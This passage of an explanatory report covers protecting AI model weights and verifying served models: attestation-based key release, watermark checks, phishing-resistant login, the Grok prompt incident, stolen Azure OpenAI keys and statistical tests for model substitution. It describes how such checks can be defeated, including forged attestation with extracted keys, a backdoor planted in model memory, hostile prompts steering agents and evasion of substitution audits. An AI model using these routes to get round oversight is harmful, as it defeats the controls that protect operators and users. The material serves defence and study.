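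If the hospital receives a model under this scheme, it holds the encrypted weights but not the decryption key. A service called a key broker controls the release of that key under conditions the developer has signed. Each time the hospital starts the model, its server and the broker go through the same exchange.

The server asks the broker for a challenge, a value that works only once, so the hospital cannot reuse an old attestation from a machine that has since changed.

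**Attestation.** The server's processor signs a statement containing the challenge, a measurement of the running software, and a transport key that the broker will use to send its answer safely. The conditions may also require evidence from the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a model's calculations.

The broker verifies the signatures and follows the certificates back to an authority it trusts, normally the chip maker. It confirms that nobody has revoked the certificates, that the evidence is fresh, and that the measured software meets the developer's conditions.

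**Key release.** If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only the software that passed the check can open it. Otherwise it sends no key, and the weights stay unreadable. The developer can later withdraw its approval, which makes the next request fail.

OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public test suite is much weaker evidence that the exchange works. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic using made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the model's side of the exchange in a single ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Passing the tests therefore shows that the code handles artificial evidence as its designers intended, but a developer would still have to test the machine that will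 hold the weights.

Extracted keys are a more serious problem, because attestation depends on nobody being able to read the signing key out of the chip. An attacker who extracts the key can use an ordinary computer to sign a fresh challenge, the measurement of the approved software and a transport key of their choosing. The broker can't tell whether a signature came from the chip or from a copy of its key, so every check succeeds and the broker sends the attacker the decryption key. The attacker can then decrypt the weights and keep them. Revoking the chip's certificate afterwards prevents further key releases but doesn't recover the weights.

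Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on chips of this type. OPAQUE cites their work but doesn't claim to solve the problem. The risk is greatest in the situation the scheme is designed for, where a customer the developer doesn't trust has the machine in its own building. If the model runs in a commercial cloud, the customer can't easily open the server, but the developer has to trust the cloud company's staff.

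### A watermark that the device checks

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2025) uses secure hardware for the opposite purpose, to stop a device from running any model except the one its manufacturer installed. The intended targets are resellers who buy phones or similar devices and replace the built-in model before selling them on. The method would presumably also stop an owner from installing a different model.

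Many such devices have a secure area, a part of the processor that other software can't read or alter. On common phone chips it has only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory, but an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 8 gigabytes even when compressed to 8 bits per weight. AttestLLM enlarges the secure area to 512 megabytes and checks a few layers of the model at a time, while the model itself runs outside the secure area.

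Before the device ships, the manufacturer adds a watermark to every layer. It does this by adjusting the layer's weights to minimise

$$|W_i(M_i'(A_{i-1}))-B_i|+\alpha\|M_i'-M_i\|^2.$$

Here $M_i$ is the original layer, $M_i'$ is the marked one, and $A_{i-1}$ is a saved input to that layer. The layer should carry the bit string $B_i$, and the secret matrix $W_i$ converts the layer's output into bits. The first term makes the output carry the right bits. The second keeps the weights close to their original values so that the model works as before, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Compression can damage the mark, so the manufacturer repeats the adjustment after compression.

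While the model is answering, the secure area copies in a few randomly chosen layers after every 100 tokens, feeds them the saved inputs and reads the bits. If even one bit is wrong, the device resets.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama3-8B compressed to 8 bits, which has 32 layers. They altered four layers for "partial replacement" and all 32 for "full replacement".

| Model on the device | Watermark bits read correctly | Layers that passed |
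|---|---|---|
| Marked and unaltered | 100% | 100% |
| Marked, then four layers altered | 94.06% | 87.50% |
| Marked, then every layer altered | 84.84% | 0% |
| Never marked | 67.71% | 0% |

The "replacement" in this test was only the marked model fine-tuned on another dataset. This is harder to detect than a different model because more of the mark survives. With every layer altered, about 85% of the bits were still correct, so a rule requiring only 80% would have accepted the model. The strict rule rejected it on every layer.

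Full replacement would therefore fail the first check. With partial replacement, the device notices only when it happens to pick an altered layer. It checks four layers per round, so the chance of missing all four altered ones for $r$ rounds is

$$\left(\frac{\binom{28}{4}}{\binom{32}{4}}\right)^r \approx 0.57^r.$$

An altered model has about a 0.36% chance of passing ten rounds of checks, which span 1,000 tokens. A reply of 100 tokens gets only one check, which an altered model would pass 57% of the time. If the attacker had altered just one layer, the model would have about a 26% chance of passing all ten rounds. The manufacturer can check more layers, or check more often, but this slows replies.

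At these settings, the checks increased the time per token by an average of 8.3% across six models compressed to 8 bits, while running the whole model inside the secure area increased it by 626.3%. The watermark had almost no effect on text quality.

The security claims have less support than the speed measurements. Zhang and colleagues tested only the replacement attacks. They only argue that the design would prevent forged watermarks and stop an attacker from showing the secure area one model while running another. They also assume that the operating system is trustworthy and that the attacker can't tamper with the secure area. A reseller with physical access to the device might be able to compromise either one.

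The watermark could also miss a very small edit. Lazarus changes a few neurons that rarely activate, and if they stayed inactive on the saved inputs, the layer's output would be the same and every watermark bit would still be correct. Hashing the sampled layers inside the secure area would catch the edit. Zhang and colleagues don't test this simpler method. They measure their own method only against running the entire model in the secure area.

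## Multifactor authentication for the people who can change a model

A signature on a model file is only as trustworthy as the signer's account. Attestation has a similar weakness, because someone who takes over the account that sets a key broker's conditions can release the weights to the wrong machine. Passwords protect these accounts poorly, because people reuse passwords and type them into fake login pages. MFA requires a second kind of evidence, but some kinds are nearly as easy to steal as a password.

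The people who need multifactor authentication work for different organizations, depending on how the model is deployed. With an online service, the developer's or provider's engineers control the weights and the machines, while the application builder's staff control the system prompt. With an open-weight model, the customer's administrators can change everything.

### Kinds of login factor

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the login rules for federal agencies, and private companies can adopt them. The current rules, in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), use three kinds of factor: something a person knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone or a hardware key; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Two passwords count as one factor, and a fingerprint counts only alongside a physical device.

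NIST defines three levels of assurance for logins. A password alone is enough for level 1, and level 2 requires two factors. Level 3 requires two factors as well, and one must be a cryptographic key that can't leave its hardware. The login must also resist phishing, in which an impostor's site tricks someone into logging in. Federal agencies must use phishing-resistant logins for their own staff, contractors and partners. Level 3 seems a sensible minimum for anyone who can change a widely used model.

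Texted codes are a much weaker choice. In NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the phone network is the only "restricted" way to deliver a second factor. An organisation that uses it has to warn users about the risks, offer them another method and plan for when NIST stops accepting it. An attacker can persuade the phone company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card, so NIST advises checking for a recent SIM change before sending a code. Codes sent by email don't count as a factor. NIST has also stopped accepting phone prompts that only ask the user to approve a login, because attackers send repeated requests until the user approves one to make them stop.

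An attacker is much more likely to succeed by getting the user to type a code into the wrong page than by guessing it. NIST caps consecutive failed attempts at 100, which gives an attacker about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code.

### Why a hardware key resists phishing

Suppose an engineer who can edit a model's system prompt receives an email that links to a convincing copy of her company's login page. She types her password, and the attacker's server enters it on the real site, which texts her a code. She types the code into the fake page too, and the attacker uses it to log in. NIST lets a texted code stay valid for up to ten minutes, and this relay takes seconds. A code from an authenticator app fails in the same way, because it shows that she has her phone but not which site she meant to log in to.

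A hardware key is a small device that connects to a computer by USB or over a short-range wireless link. A passkey works in the same way but usually sits on a phone or laptop. When the engineer registers either one with the real site, it creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that site's domain name, stores the private key and sends the site the public key. Each later login takes four steps:

1. The site sends a challenge, a random value of at least 64 bits that it has not used before.
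2. The browser passes the challenge to the hardware key, along with the domain name of the site it is actually connected to.
3. The engineer touches the key and enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint.
4. The hardware key signs the challenge with the private key for that domain, and the site checks the signature with the public key it stored.

If $c$ is the challenge and $k_d$ is the private key for domain $d$, the response is

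$$r = \mathrm{Sign}_{k_d}(c).$$

An attacker running a fake site at another domain, $d'$, can fetch a fresh challenge from the real site and pass it to the engineer's browser. But the browser gives the hardware key the name $d'$, and the key can't sign because it has no private key for that domain. Even if the engineer had registered at the fake site, the hardware key would sign with $k_{d'}$ and the real site would reject the signature. She is therefore safe even if she doesn't notice the misspelt address. NIST's definition of a phishing-resistant login requires that it not rely on the user being vigilant.

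A fresh challenge makes a recorded response useless, as it does in attestation. The touch, which NIST calls authentication intent, makes it harder for malware on the engineer's laptop to log in without her noticing.

NIST calls this method verifier name binding. Its weak point is the certificate that browsers use to confirm a website's domain name. An attacker who tricks a certificate authority into issuing one for the real domain, and can also redirect the engineer's traffic, can make the fake site look genuine to the browser. Channel binding prevents this attack by having the key sign an identifier of the encrypted connection, so a response made on one connection fails on another. The smart cards that US government staff carry work this way. NIST considers channel binding more secure but accepts both methods, which seems reasonable because obtaining a false certificate is much harder than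 sending a phishing email.

Many passkeys synchronise through a cloud account, which copies the private key to the user's other devices. This helps when someone loses a phone, but it lets the private key leave its hardware, so NIST bars synchronised passkeys at level 3. For the few people who can change a model, a separate hardware key is probably worth the inconvenience.

An attacker may find it easier to add a key than to steal one. Sakimura (2025), in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance and account hijack*, argues that NIST's rules allow someone who has logged in at level 1, for example with only a password, to add a level 3 key to the account. A thief with the password could add his own hardware key and pass the strongest check from then on. NIST is stricter about a smaller matter. A user can't reset the count of failed attempts on a strong login method from a session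 that began with a weaker one. A company can close the gap by banning password-only sessions on important accounts and requiring an existing hardware key before anyone adds another.

### RAND's Security Level 3

Login is only one part of what the research institute RAND proposes for protecting model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out five security levels for defending against increasingly capable attackers. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) develops the middle level into 262 controls against 31 attack routes that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed the controls to defend against organised criminals and insiders, and for developers to introduce in stages over six to twelve months.

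RAND selected its controls for model weights from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and adapted them, so their wording may differ from the original. The catalogue calls for MFA on privileged accounts, the ones that can change a system. It also calls for separation of duties, which means dividing sensitive work so that, for instance, the person who writes a change isn't the person who installs it. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions needed for the job, so most of a developer's engineers could query a model without being able to copy its weights. Staff must review each proposed change and record a decision before anyone carries it out. The catalogue also includes the option of dual authorisation, where the system acts only after two authorised people have approved. In another, more specific guide for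 AI systems, also from 2026, RAND tells operators to encrypt the weights and restrict access according to each person's role and privileges.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries, also recommends phishing-resistant MFA for access to information and services. It advises encrypting the weights and storing the encryption keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. The agencies want operators to assume that someone will break in or already has. An operator should therefore be able to cut off a suspect user immediately and, in a major incident, close every incoming connection to the model.

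Counting controls doesn't measure protection, and RAND's timetable is a design target. A developer that already has good security may well meet it, but twelve months could be very tight for a small company that starts with shared passwords. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't verify it.

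Level 3 isn't designed to stop the most capable governments. To defend against them, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities at level 5, with strict partitions and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND says such centres could be built with proven technology, but they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Few commercial services could accept those limits, and RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

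Security Level 3 also focuses on weights, but much of a model's behaviour depends on other things. A developer could guard the weights well and still let one employee rewrite the system prompt. Someone who wants to change a model's answers, rather than steal the model, would probably start with the system prompt.

### Five routes to an altered model

Authentication supports integrity indirectly, by making it more likely that the person making a change owns the account and by making the record of who changed what more reliable. But it doesn't check whether the change itself is good or bad. MFA reliably blocks only one of five common ways to alter a model or its behaviour.

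| Route | Effect of MFA | Other controls needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | Blocks it if the second factor resists phishing | Strict rules for adding keys and recovering accounts |
| Stolen session | Little, because the theft comes after login | Fresh login before each change, monitoring |
| Authorised insider | None | Two-person approval, monitoring |
| Poisoned upstream file | None | Signing, comparison with the original |
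| Hostile prompt | None | Limits on what the model can do, monitoring |

An attacker with a stolen session doesn't need to log in. After a user logs in, the site and the browser share a session secret, often a cookie, so that the user doesn't have to log in again for each action. NIST prefers this to constant logins, which tempt people to find workarounds. Malware that copies the secret can let an attacker continue the session from another computer. At level 3, a session can last at most 12 hours, and NIST recommends ending it after 15 minutes of inactivity. An attacker who stays active can avoid the inactivity limit and have up to 12 hours to rewrite a prompt.

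A better defence is to require a new touch of the hardware key before each sensitive change. The attacker with the copied session then can't make these changes, because the engineer has the key. Malware on her computer could still show her a harmless edit while submitting a different one, which her touch would approve.

Two-person approval helps here as well as against insiders. One engineer proposes a change, and the system computes a hash of the exact text or file. A colleague reviews it on a different computer and approves that hash using their own hardware key. The system that installs changes checks for both approvals and refuses anything that doesn't match. Neither person should be able to alter the approval rules alone, because a single account with that power would be a shared point of failure, which makes layers less useful than they appear.

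Two insiders can still defeat this arrangement by colluding, and a busy reviewer may approve a colleague's work without reading it. Emergencies also create pressure for an override, because the person on call may need to remove a dangerous prompt while everyone else is asleep. One compromise is to let a single person restore the last approved version but require two people to install a new one.

A poisoned model can be installed despite a secure login and human review. Help Net Security describes an attack called BadEngram, in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor in the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they learned. In one controlled experiment, they changed only about 0.02% of the parameters. An administrator could log in with a hardware key and install such a model, and a colleague approving the installation would see only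 a file name and a hash. The approval system should check the publisher's signature automatically, and engineers need to compare the weights of a modified copy with the original.

A hostile prompt can steer a model away from its instructions without altering any file. The text may come from a user or from a web page that the application retrieves, and its effect normally ends with the conversation. Multifactor authentication doesn't prevent this, because a legitimate customer with a hardware key can send a hostile prompt, and the writer of a web page never logs in. The risk is greater if the model works as an agent that can edit files or change settings, because a hostile prompt can then cause a permanent change. An operator can reduce that risk by denying the agent permission to alter its own prompt or weights, and by monitoring what it does.

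### The change to Grok's instructions

The unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 is a useful test case because whoever made it got around an existing review process. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement, which dates the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that xAI didn't disclose who was responsible.

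If an employee made the change, as xAI's response suggests, MFA would have let it through. If an outsider had stolen an employee's login, a phishing-resistant factor might have helped. In either case, an enforced second approval would have stopped someone acting alone. Apparently, it was possible to install a prompt without going through the old review process. Until a company closes every such path, review works mainly for people who choose to follow it.

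xAI had also had a warning. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company had blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February. All this is xAI's own account, and an unnamed employee is a convenient explanation for an embarrassing failure. But even on that account, one person could still bypass the process three months after the first incident.

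xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review each change. This makes approved changes visible, which is valuable in a different way from MFA, because outsiders can object to a prompt that the company itself approved. It does much less about secret changes. Someone who can bypass internal review could edit the live prompt and leave the published copy alone. To catch that, xAI would need a program that regularly compares the prompt in use with the last approved version and raises an alarm when they differ.

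### Stolen keys for Azure OpenAI

Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 involved a credential that MFA didn't cover. Programs usually identify themselves to a model service with an API key, a secret string sent with every request. The service treats anyone who sends the key as the customer.

As ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports, Microsoft found in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys for its Azure OpenAI service to generate illicit content. The thieves had scraped the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four alleged developers of the tools used in the scheme, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

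Microsoft divides the group into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often in paid tiers; and users. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the tools included reverse proxies, servers that sit between a user and the service. A proxy holding the stolen keys let users reach the service without their own accounts. They allegedly made thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. These are allegations in a civil lawsuit. An anonymous tipster from inside the feuding group told Microsoft's lawyers by email that one proxy had more than 3,500 users, but such tips are poor evidence.

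Azure OpenAI already had several layers of protection. Customers had to give accurate names and locations and meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria. Classifiers checked both prompts and outputs, and an abuse-monitoring system looked for repeated violations. A stolen API key got past the eligibility check because Microsoft had already approved the customer it belonged to. Protecting that customer's Azure login with hardware keys would not have blocked the stolen key, because a request carrying an API key never reaches the login page.

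Microsoft also accuses the group of altering the services' capabilities and bypassing their safeguards. Microsoft describes misuse of a running model, not a change to its weights. This is less serious for the model's integrity than the Grok case, because other customers still received the normal service. The customers whose keys leaked had requests made in their name and may have been billed for them.

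### Credentials for programs

A program that queries a model overnight has nobody to touch a hardware key or enter a PIN. It can hold a cryptographic key and sign a challenge, but NIST's level 3 requires the person logging in to act deliberately each time. Leaving a hardware key permanently plugged in with the touch switched off would remove the feature that makes it safer than a file on the disk. Programs therefore need credentials designed for them.

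A program that uses short-lived credentials doesn't have to store a permanent secret. Suppose the software company behind the pharmacist's assistant runs its program in a commercial cloud. The company tells the model provider which cloud account and which program to trust. When the program starts, it asks the cloud for a signed statement of its identity and sends the statement to the model provider. The model provider checks the signature and returns an access token that might last an hour, and the program repeats the exchange before the token expires. Sigstore applies the same idea when it issues ten-minute certificates to people and build systems.

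If a developer accidentally publishes a permanent API key in July and a thief finds it in September, the key will still work unless somebody has revoked it. A one-hour token would have expired long before. Short-lived tokens would probably have prevented much of the key scraping that Microsoft describes, because few people copy a secret from a public page within an hour after it appears.

Short-lived tokens give less protection against an intruder on the company's server. The intruder can request new tokens for as long as the break-in lasts, just as the real program does. The intruder can also copy a token and use it elsewhere until it expires, unless the provider ties it to a private key. With client-authenticated TLS, a form of encrypted connection that NIST cites as an example of channel binding, the program proves that it holds the private key each time it connects. A provider that ties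 tokens to this key can reject a copied token sent from another machine, provided the key stays in protected hardware.

Some customers have no cloud platform to verify their programs' identity. A student running a script on a laptop, for example, will probably keep using a fixed key. The provider can limit the damage from a stolen key with a spending cap, a list of permitted network addresses and a quick way to replace the key. It should also give the key only the permissions it needs. The pharmacist's assistant needs to send questions and receive answers, so its credential shouldn't allow changes to the system prompt.

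AI agents make this more pressing because they also act through machine credentials. In October 2026 three US government bodies, including NIST, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should give each agent only the access its task requires, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway and monitor channels that could copy the weights especially closely. The practices cover harmful actions that nobody told the agent to take, which excludes those caused by hostile prompts. Limiting permissions should help in both cases, because a restricted credential limits what the agent can do whatever caused its behaviour.

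### Identity checks and what strong login costs

Some developers and providers now check who may use their restricted models, but an identity check is different from a strong login. A passkey shows that the same person has come back, and NIST allows the account behind it to be under a pseudonym. An identity check ties the account to a real person or company. Azure OpenAI's eligibility criteria are an identity check, and Microsoft gives full control over content filters only to customers it has approved. Microsoft's complaint describes several accepted login methods and doesn't mention a compulsory hardware key. This leaves a gap, because vetting a customer achieves little if a thief can use the customer's credential.

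For a small team of engineers, the main drawback of strong login is that they can get locked out. NIST requires a hardware key to disable itself after at most ten wrong PINs in a row. An attacker can also deliberately enter wrong codes to lock an engineer out during an attack. A spare key in a safe is an inexpensive solution to most of this. Recovery by telephone is riskier, because an impostor can also call the help desk.

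Fingerprint and face checks sometimes reject the right person. NIST recommends a false rejection rate below 5%. At 5%, a team of 40 people who each log in once a day would see about two false rejections a day, though most people would succeed on the next try. NIST also requires a false match rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect accuracy. Organisations have to offer an alternative to biometrics. NIST prefers comparing the fingerprint or face on the user's own device, because a central system is open to attack on a larger scale.

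Multifactor authentication creates different problems when a service has millions of users. Some users live where mobile coverage is too poor for texted codes, and others can't afford a recent phone or don't have the documents needed for an identity check. Collecting those documents also creates a store of sensitive data that someone could steal. NIST requires services to give users an easy-to-find way to complain about login problems. It also forbids services from making people agree to unrelated uses of their personal details as a condition of service. These rules bind a private AI company only if it chooses to follow them or a contract requires it to.

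A broad identity requirement can exclude people who have done nothing wrong. *Tech Extra The Model You Downloaded*, from the newsletter siliconsandstudio, reports that controls on two Anthropic models in 2026, including Mythos 5, depended on users' nationality. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide until the controls ended on 30 June, and even users the controls would have allowed lost access. A passkey wouldn't have helped, because it contains no evidence of citizenship.

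## Testing from outside which model an API serves

With a strong login, a provider can be fairly sure which customer is calling, but the customer has no similar assurance about which model is answering. An API reply usually includes a model name, but whoever runs the server can put any name there. The customer can check the model only by sending questions and studying the answers.

Asking a model what it is is an unreliable way to identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open-weight models questions like "Which model are you?", 500 times each. The replies named at most the model's family and developer. The models were right about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A one-line system prompt saying that the model was Meta's LLaMA usually made models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba give the wrong name.

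### Innocent and suspect differences

If the promised model has open weights, a tester can run a copy and compare its replies with the API's. The replies to the same prompt often differ even when the API does serve that model, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the serving software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely tokens.

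Replies can still differ when the random draw is removed. Cai and colleagues set the software to always choose the most likely token and sent 100 prompts to two small models. The replies from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. Different chips and software round numbers differently, and processing several customers' requests in one batch can also change the rounding. A tiny difference can change which token is chosen, and the rest of the reply then builds on that token.

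Providers also make legitimate choices that affect every reply, such as the default temperature, a penalty on repeated words or a standard system prompt. It is much harder to excuse a provider that sends requests to a smaller or older model while charging for the promised one.

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and money and often lowers quality only slightly. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on a broad multiple-choice exam and an 8-bit version scored 77.84%. Many customers would accept that trade if they knew about it, but *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports that only two of nine providers disclosed any cost-saving method that could change the replies.

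### Comparing two samples of replies

Gao and colleagues' method compares collections of replies. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model, collects several replies to each, and tests whether both collections could plausibly have come from one distribution. The distance between the two is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

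Here $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the reference model $P$, $z$ and $z'$ are replies from the API $Q$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pairs. The function $k$ measures how similar two replies are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple version that counts the positions at which both replies have the same token. If the API runs the reference model, two replies are equally similar on average whether both come from the API, both come from the reference model, or one comes from each, so the terms cancel.

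Suppose the prompt asks for a colour and a vehicle. The reference model replies "red car", "red car" and "red bus", and the API replies "red bus", "blue bus" and "blue bus". The three pairs of reference replies match in two, one and one positions, an average of 4/3. The API's three pairs also average 4/3. The nine pairs that take one reply from each side have six matches between them, an average of 2/3. The estimated MMD is therefore

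$$\tfrac{4}{3}+\tfrac{4}{3}-2\times\tfrac{2}{3}=\tfrac{4}{3}.$$

To find out whether that distance is large, the tester can pool the six replies and split them into two groups of three in every possible way. Four of the 20 splits give a distance of at least 4/3, so a distance this large would arise by chance 20% of the time, well above the usual limit of 5%. With three replies on each side, even two samples with no words in common would not bring this figure below 10%, so the tester needs more replies.

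Gao and colleagues tried the test on five models that they had compressed or watermarked themselves, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt. The test's median power, meaning its chance of flagging an API that does differ, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from the full 32-bit ones, a difference that few customers would care about.

In a layered defence, a provider that adds a watermark by shifting the model's word choices can fail the equality test even when it serves exactly the promised weights. To avoid such false alarms, the tester would need reference replies with the same watermark, which would require some help from the provider.

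### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. They counted an endpoint as different only if its replies matched neither the full-precision weights published by Meta nor the 16-bit version. Eleven of the 31 were different, including all four at Perplexity and three of the four at Amazon Bedrock. Every endpoint at Azure and Together AI passed. They limited false positives to 1%, so chance would explain less than one of the eleven. Each test cost less than $1.

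The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. According to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication. The code is public, so others can run the same test, but the results are now only of historical interest.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But the test could not show that Perplexity had swapped the model, because a statistical distance can't distinguish fraud from other causes. In one published example, three replies from Perplexity to the same prompt all named the same publisher and year, while the reference replies varied. A lower temperature than the one requested, compression, further training or a software error could have that effect.

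### When only some requests go elsewhere

A dishonest provider can replace the model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with replies from its 8-bit version. When the 8-bit version supplied 20% of the replies, model equality testing detected the substitution no better than chance.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describe a test designed for this situation. The tester needs the claimed model's weights but only one API reply per prompt. The claimed model scores each reply by how surprising it finds the tokens:

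$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

The surprisal of the token at position $t$ is $s_t$, which is higher for less probable tokens. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal expected from the claimed model at that position. A reply from the claimed model usually scores near zero, and a score above 3 is suspicious.

An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, whereas occasionally substituting another model produces a few very odd replies. The tester therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch balance around zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares the count with a limit. The tester sets this limit by running the real model under 16 to 19 settings that an honest provider might use.

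Mei and colleagues checked the method on 26 ordinary endpoints that they treated as honest, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then simulated providers that sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of catching the substitution in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges.

The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. With short replies, the test had a 33% chance of detecting it using 200 requests and a 62% chance using 400. When that older model ran on its developer's own platform and gave long replies, the test almost never detected it, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

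The results also depend on which settings the tester accepts as honest. Mei and colleagues accepted 4-bit compression, and the test rarely flagged 4-bit endpoints on short replies, so it would be little use to a customer who had paid for full precision. If the accepted settings had not included repetition penalties, the test would have flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short replies. It did flag an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

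The reported power of model equality testing varies enormously with the situation.

| Evaluation | What the endpoint served | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Compressed or watermarked model for every reply | 77.4% (median) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different model for every reply | About 81% |
| Cai and colleagues | 8-bit version for 20% of replies | About 5%, the same as chance |
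| Mei and colleagues | Closely related model for 10% of replies | 0% |

The zero comes from a company testing its own method against a rival. Mei and colleagues adapted the older test, gave it fewer replies per prompt and required it to tolerate the same range of honest settings. The tolerance requirement seems fair for real providers, but an independent comparison would be more convincing.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a rough formula for the number of requests a tester needs:

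$$m^*=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of requests that go to the substitute, $q$ is the chance that such a request reveals the substitute, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of missing it. If 10% of requests go to the substitute, 30% of those reveal it and the tester accepts a 5% chance of missing it, the test needs about 100 requests. At a 1% share, it needs about 1,000. The real number is likely to be higher, because endpoints that serve the advertised model also sometimes give odd replies.

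### Closed models and resold access

A tester who doesn't have a closed model's weights has to compare the suspect API with the official one or with a library of known models. LLMmap, the tool Zhang and colleagues used on the resellers, sends eight questions and measures how far the answers are from those of each model in such a library.

Eleven endpoints looked like the wrong model, and another three matched the right one but at more than 1.25 times the distance measured for the official service. Zhang and colleagues also ran model equality testing on the resellers, and the result could depend on the prompts. All three versions of Gemini-2.5-flash passed with competition mathematics problems but failed with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that the resellers may have run the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short, which would also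 explain the low medical exam scores.

Customers may not notice a substitution in ordinary use. One reseller apparently served Qwen2.5-7B in place of GPT-4o-mini, at 9% more than the official price. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% on a set of difficult science questions, close to the official GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%, but only 3.33% on the mathematics problems, against 14.44%. Across the 24 endpoints, a small sample, price didn't predict how much accuracy a customer would lose.

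Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use much simpler questions. The tester repeatedly asks the model to pick an item, such as a number or a colour, from a short list. Different models tend to pick different items, so the tester compares how often each answer appears at the reseller and at the official endpoint, then combines the results for five questions into one overall probability.

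Miao and colleagues tested this on all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another, and report high detection rates with 250 requests per audit. They estimated costs for four of the models, at $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. The cost is low because the tester can store the official answers and reuse them. However, a small change in settings can make an endpoint fail the audit even when it serves the right model.

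### An auditor with a secret key

An outside tester has to identify a model by whatever behavioral patterns it happens to have. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* describes SumMark, a system that adds an artificial pattern to each model's behavior. SumMark needs a cooperative provider and a trusted auditor, but the auditor doesn't need access to the provider's servers once the service is running.

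Before launch, the auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary for each model, with limited overlap between models. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model favour its chosen words. The add-on works only on the reasoning summary, the short explanation that some services show beside an answer, so the answer itself stays almost unaffected. Later, the auditor counts the favoured words in a summary and calculates

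$$Z_m=\frac{C_m-\mu_m}{\sigma_m},$$

where $C_m$ is the count for the claimed model $m$, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. A score below a set limit suggests that another model wrote the summary.

At a 1% false positive rate, SumMark detected an average of 99.94% of substitutions on mathematics tasks and 97.5% on general ones. The main tests used four small models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Deleting words or reordering sentences made almost no difference, but translating the summaries into another language and back reduced the average detection rate to 79%. Forgery was a bigger problem, and in the worst case a substitute model trained on genuine summaries fooled the auditor 62.9% of the time.

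A provider could also pass by running the promised model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer, because SumMark checks only the summary. The design relies on one auditor to keep the key secret and judge honestly.

### Recognised tests and unseen tokens

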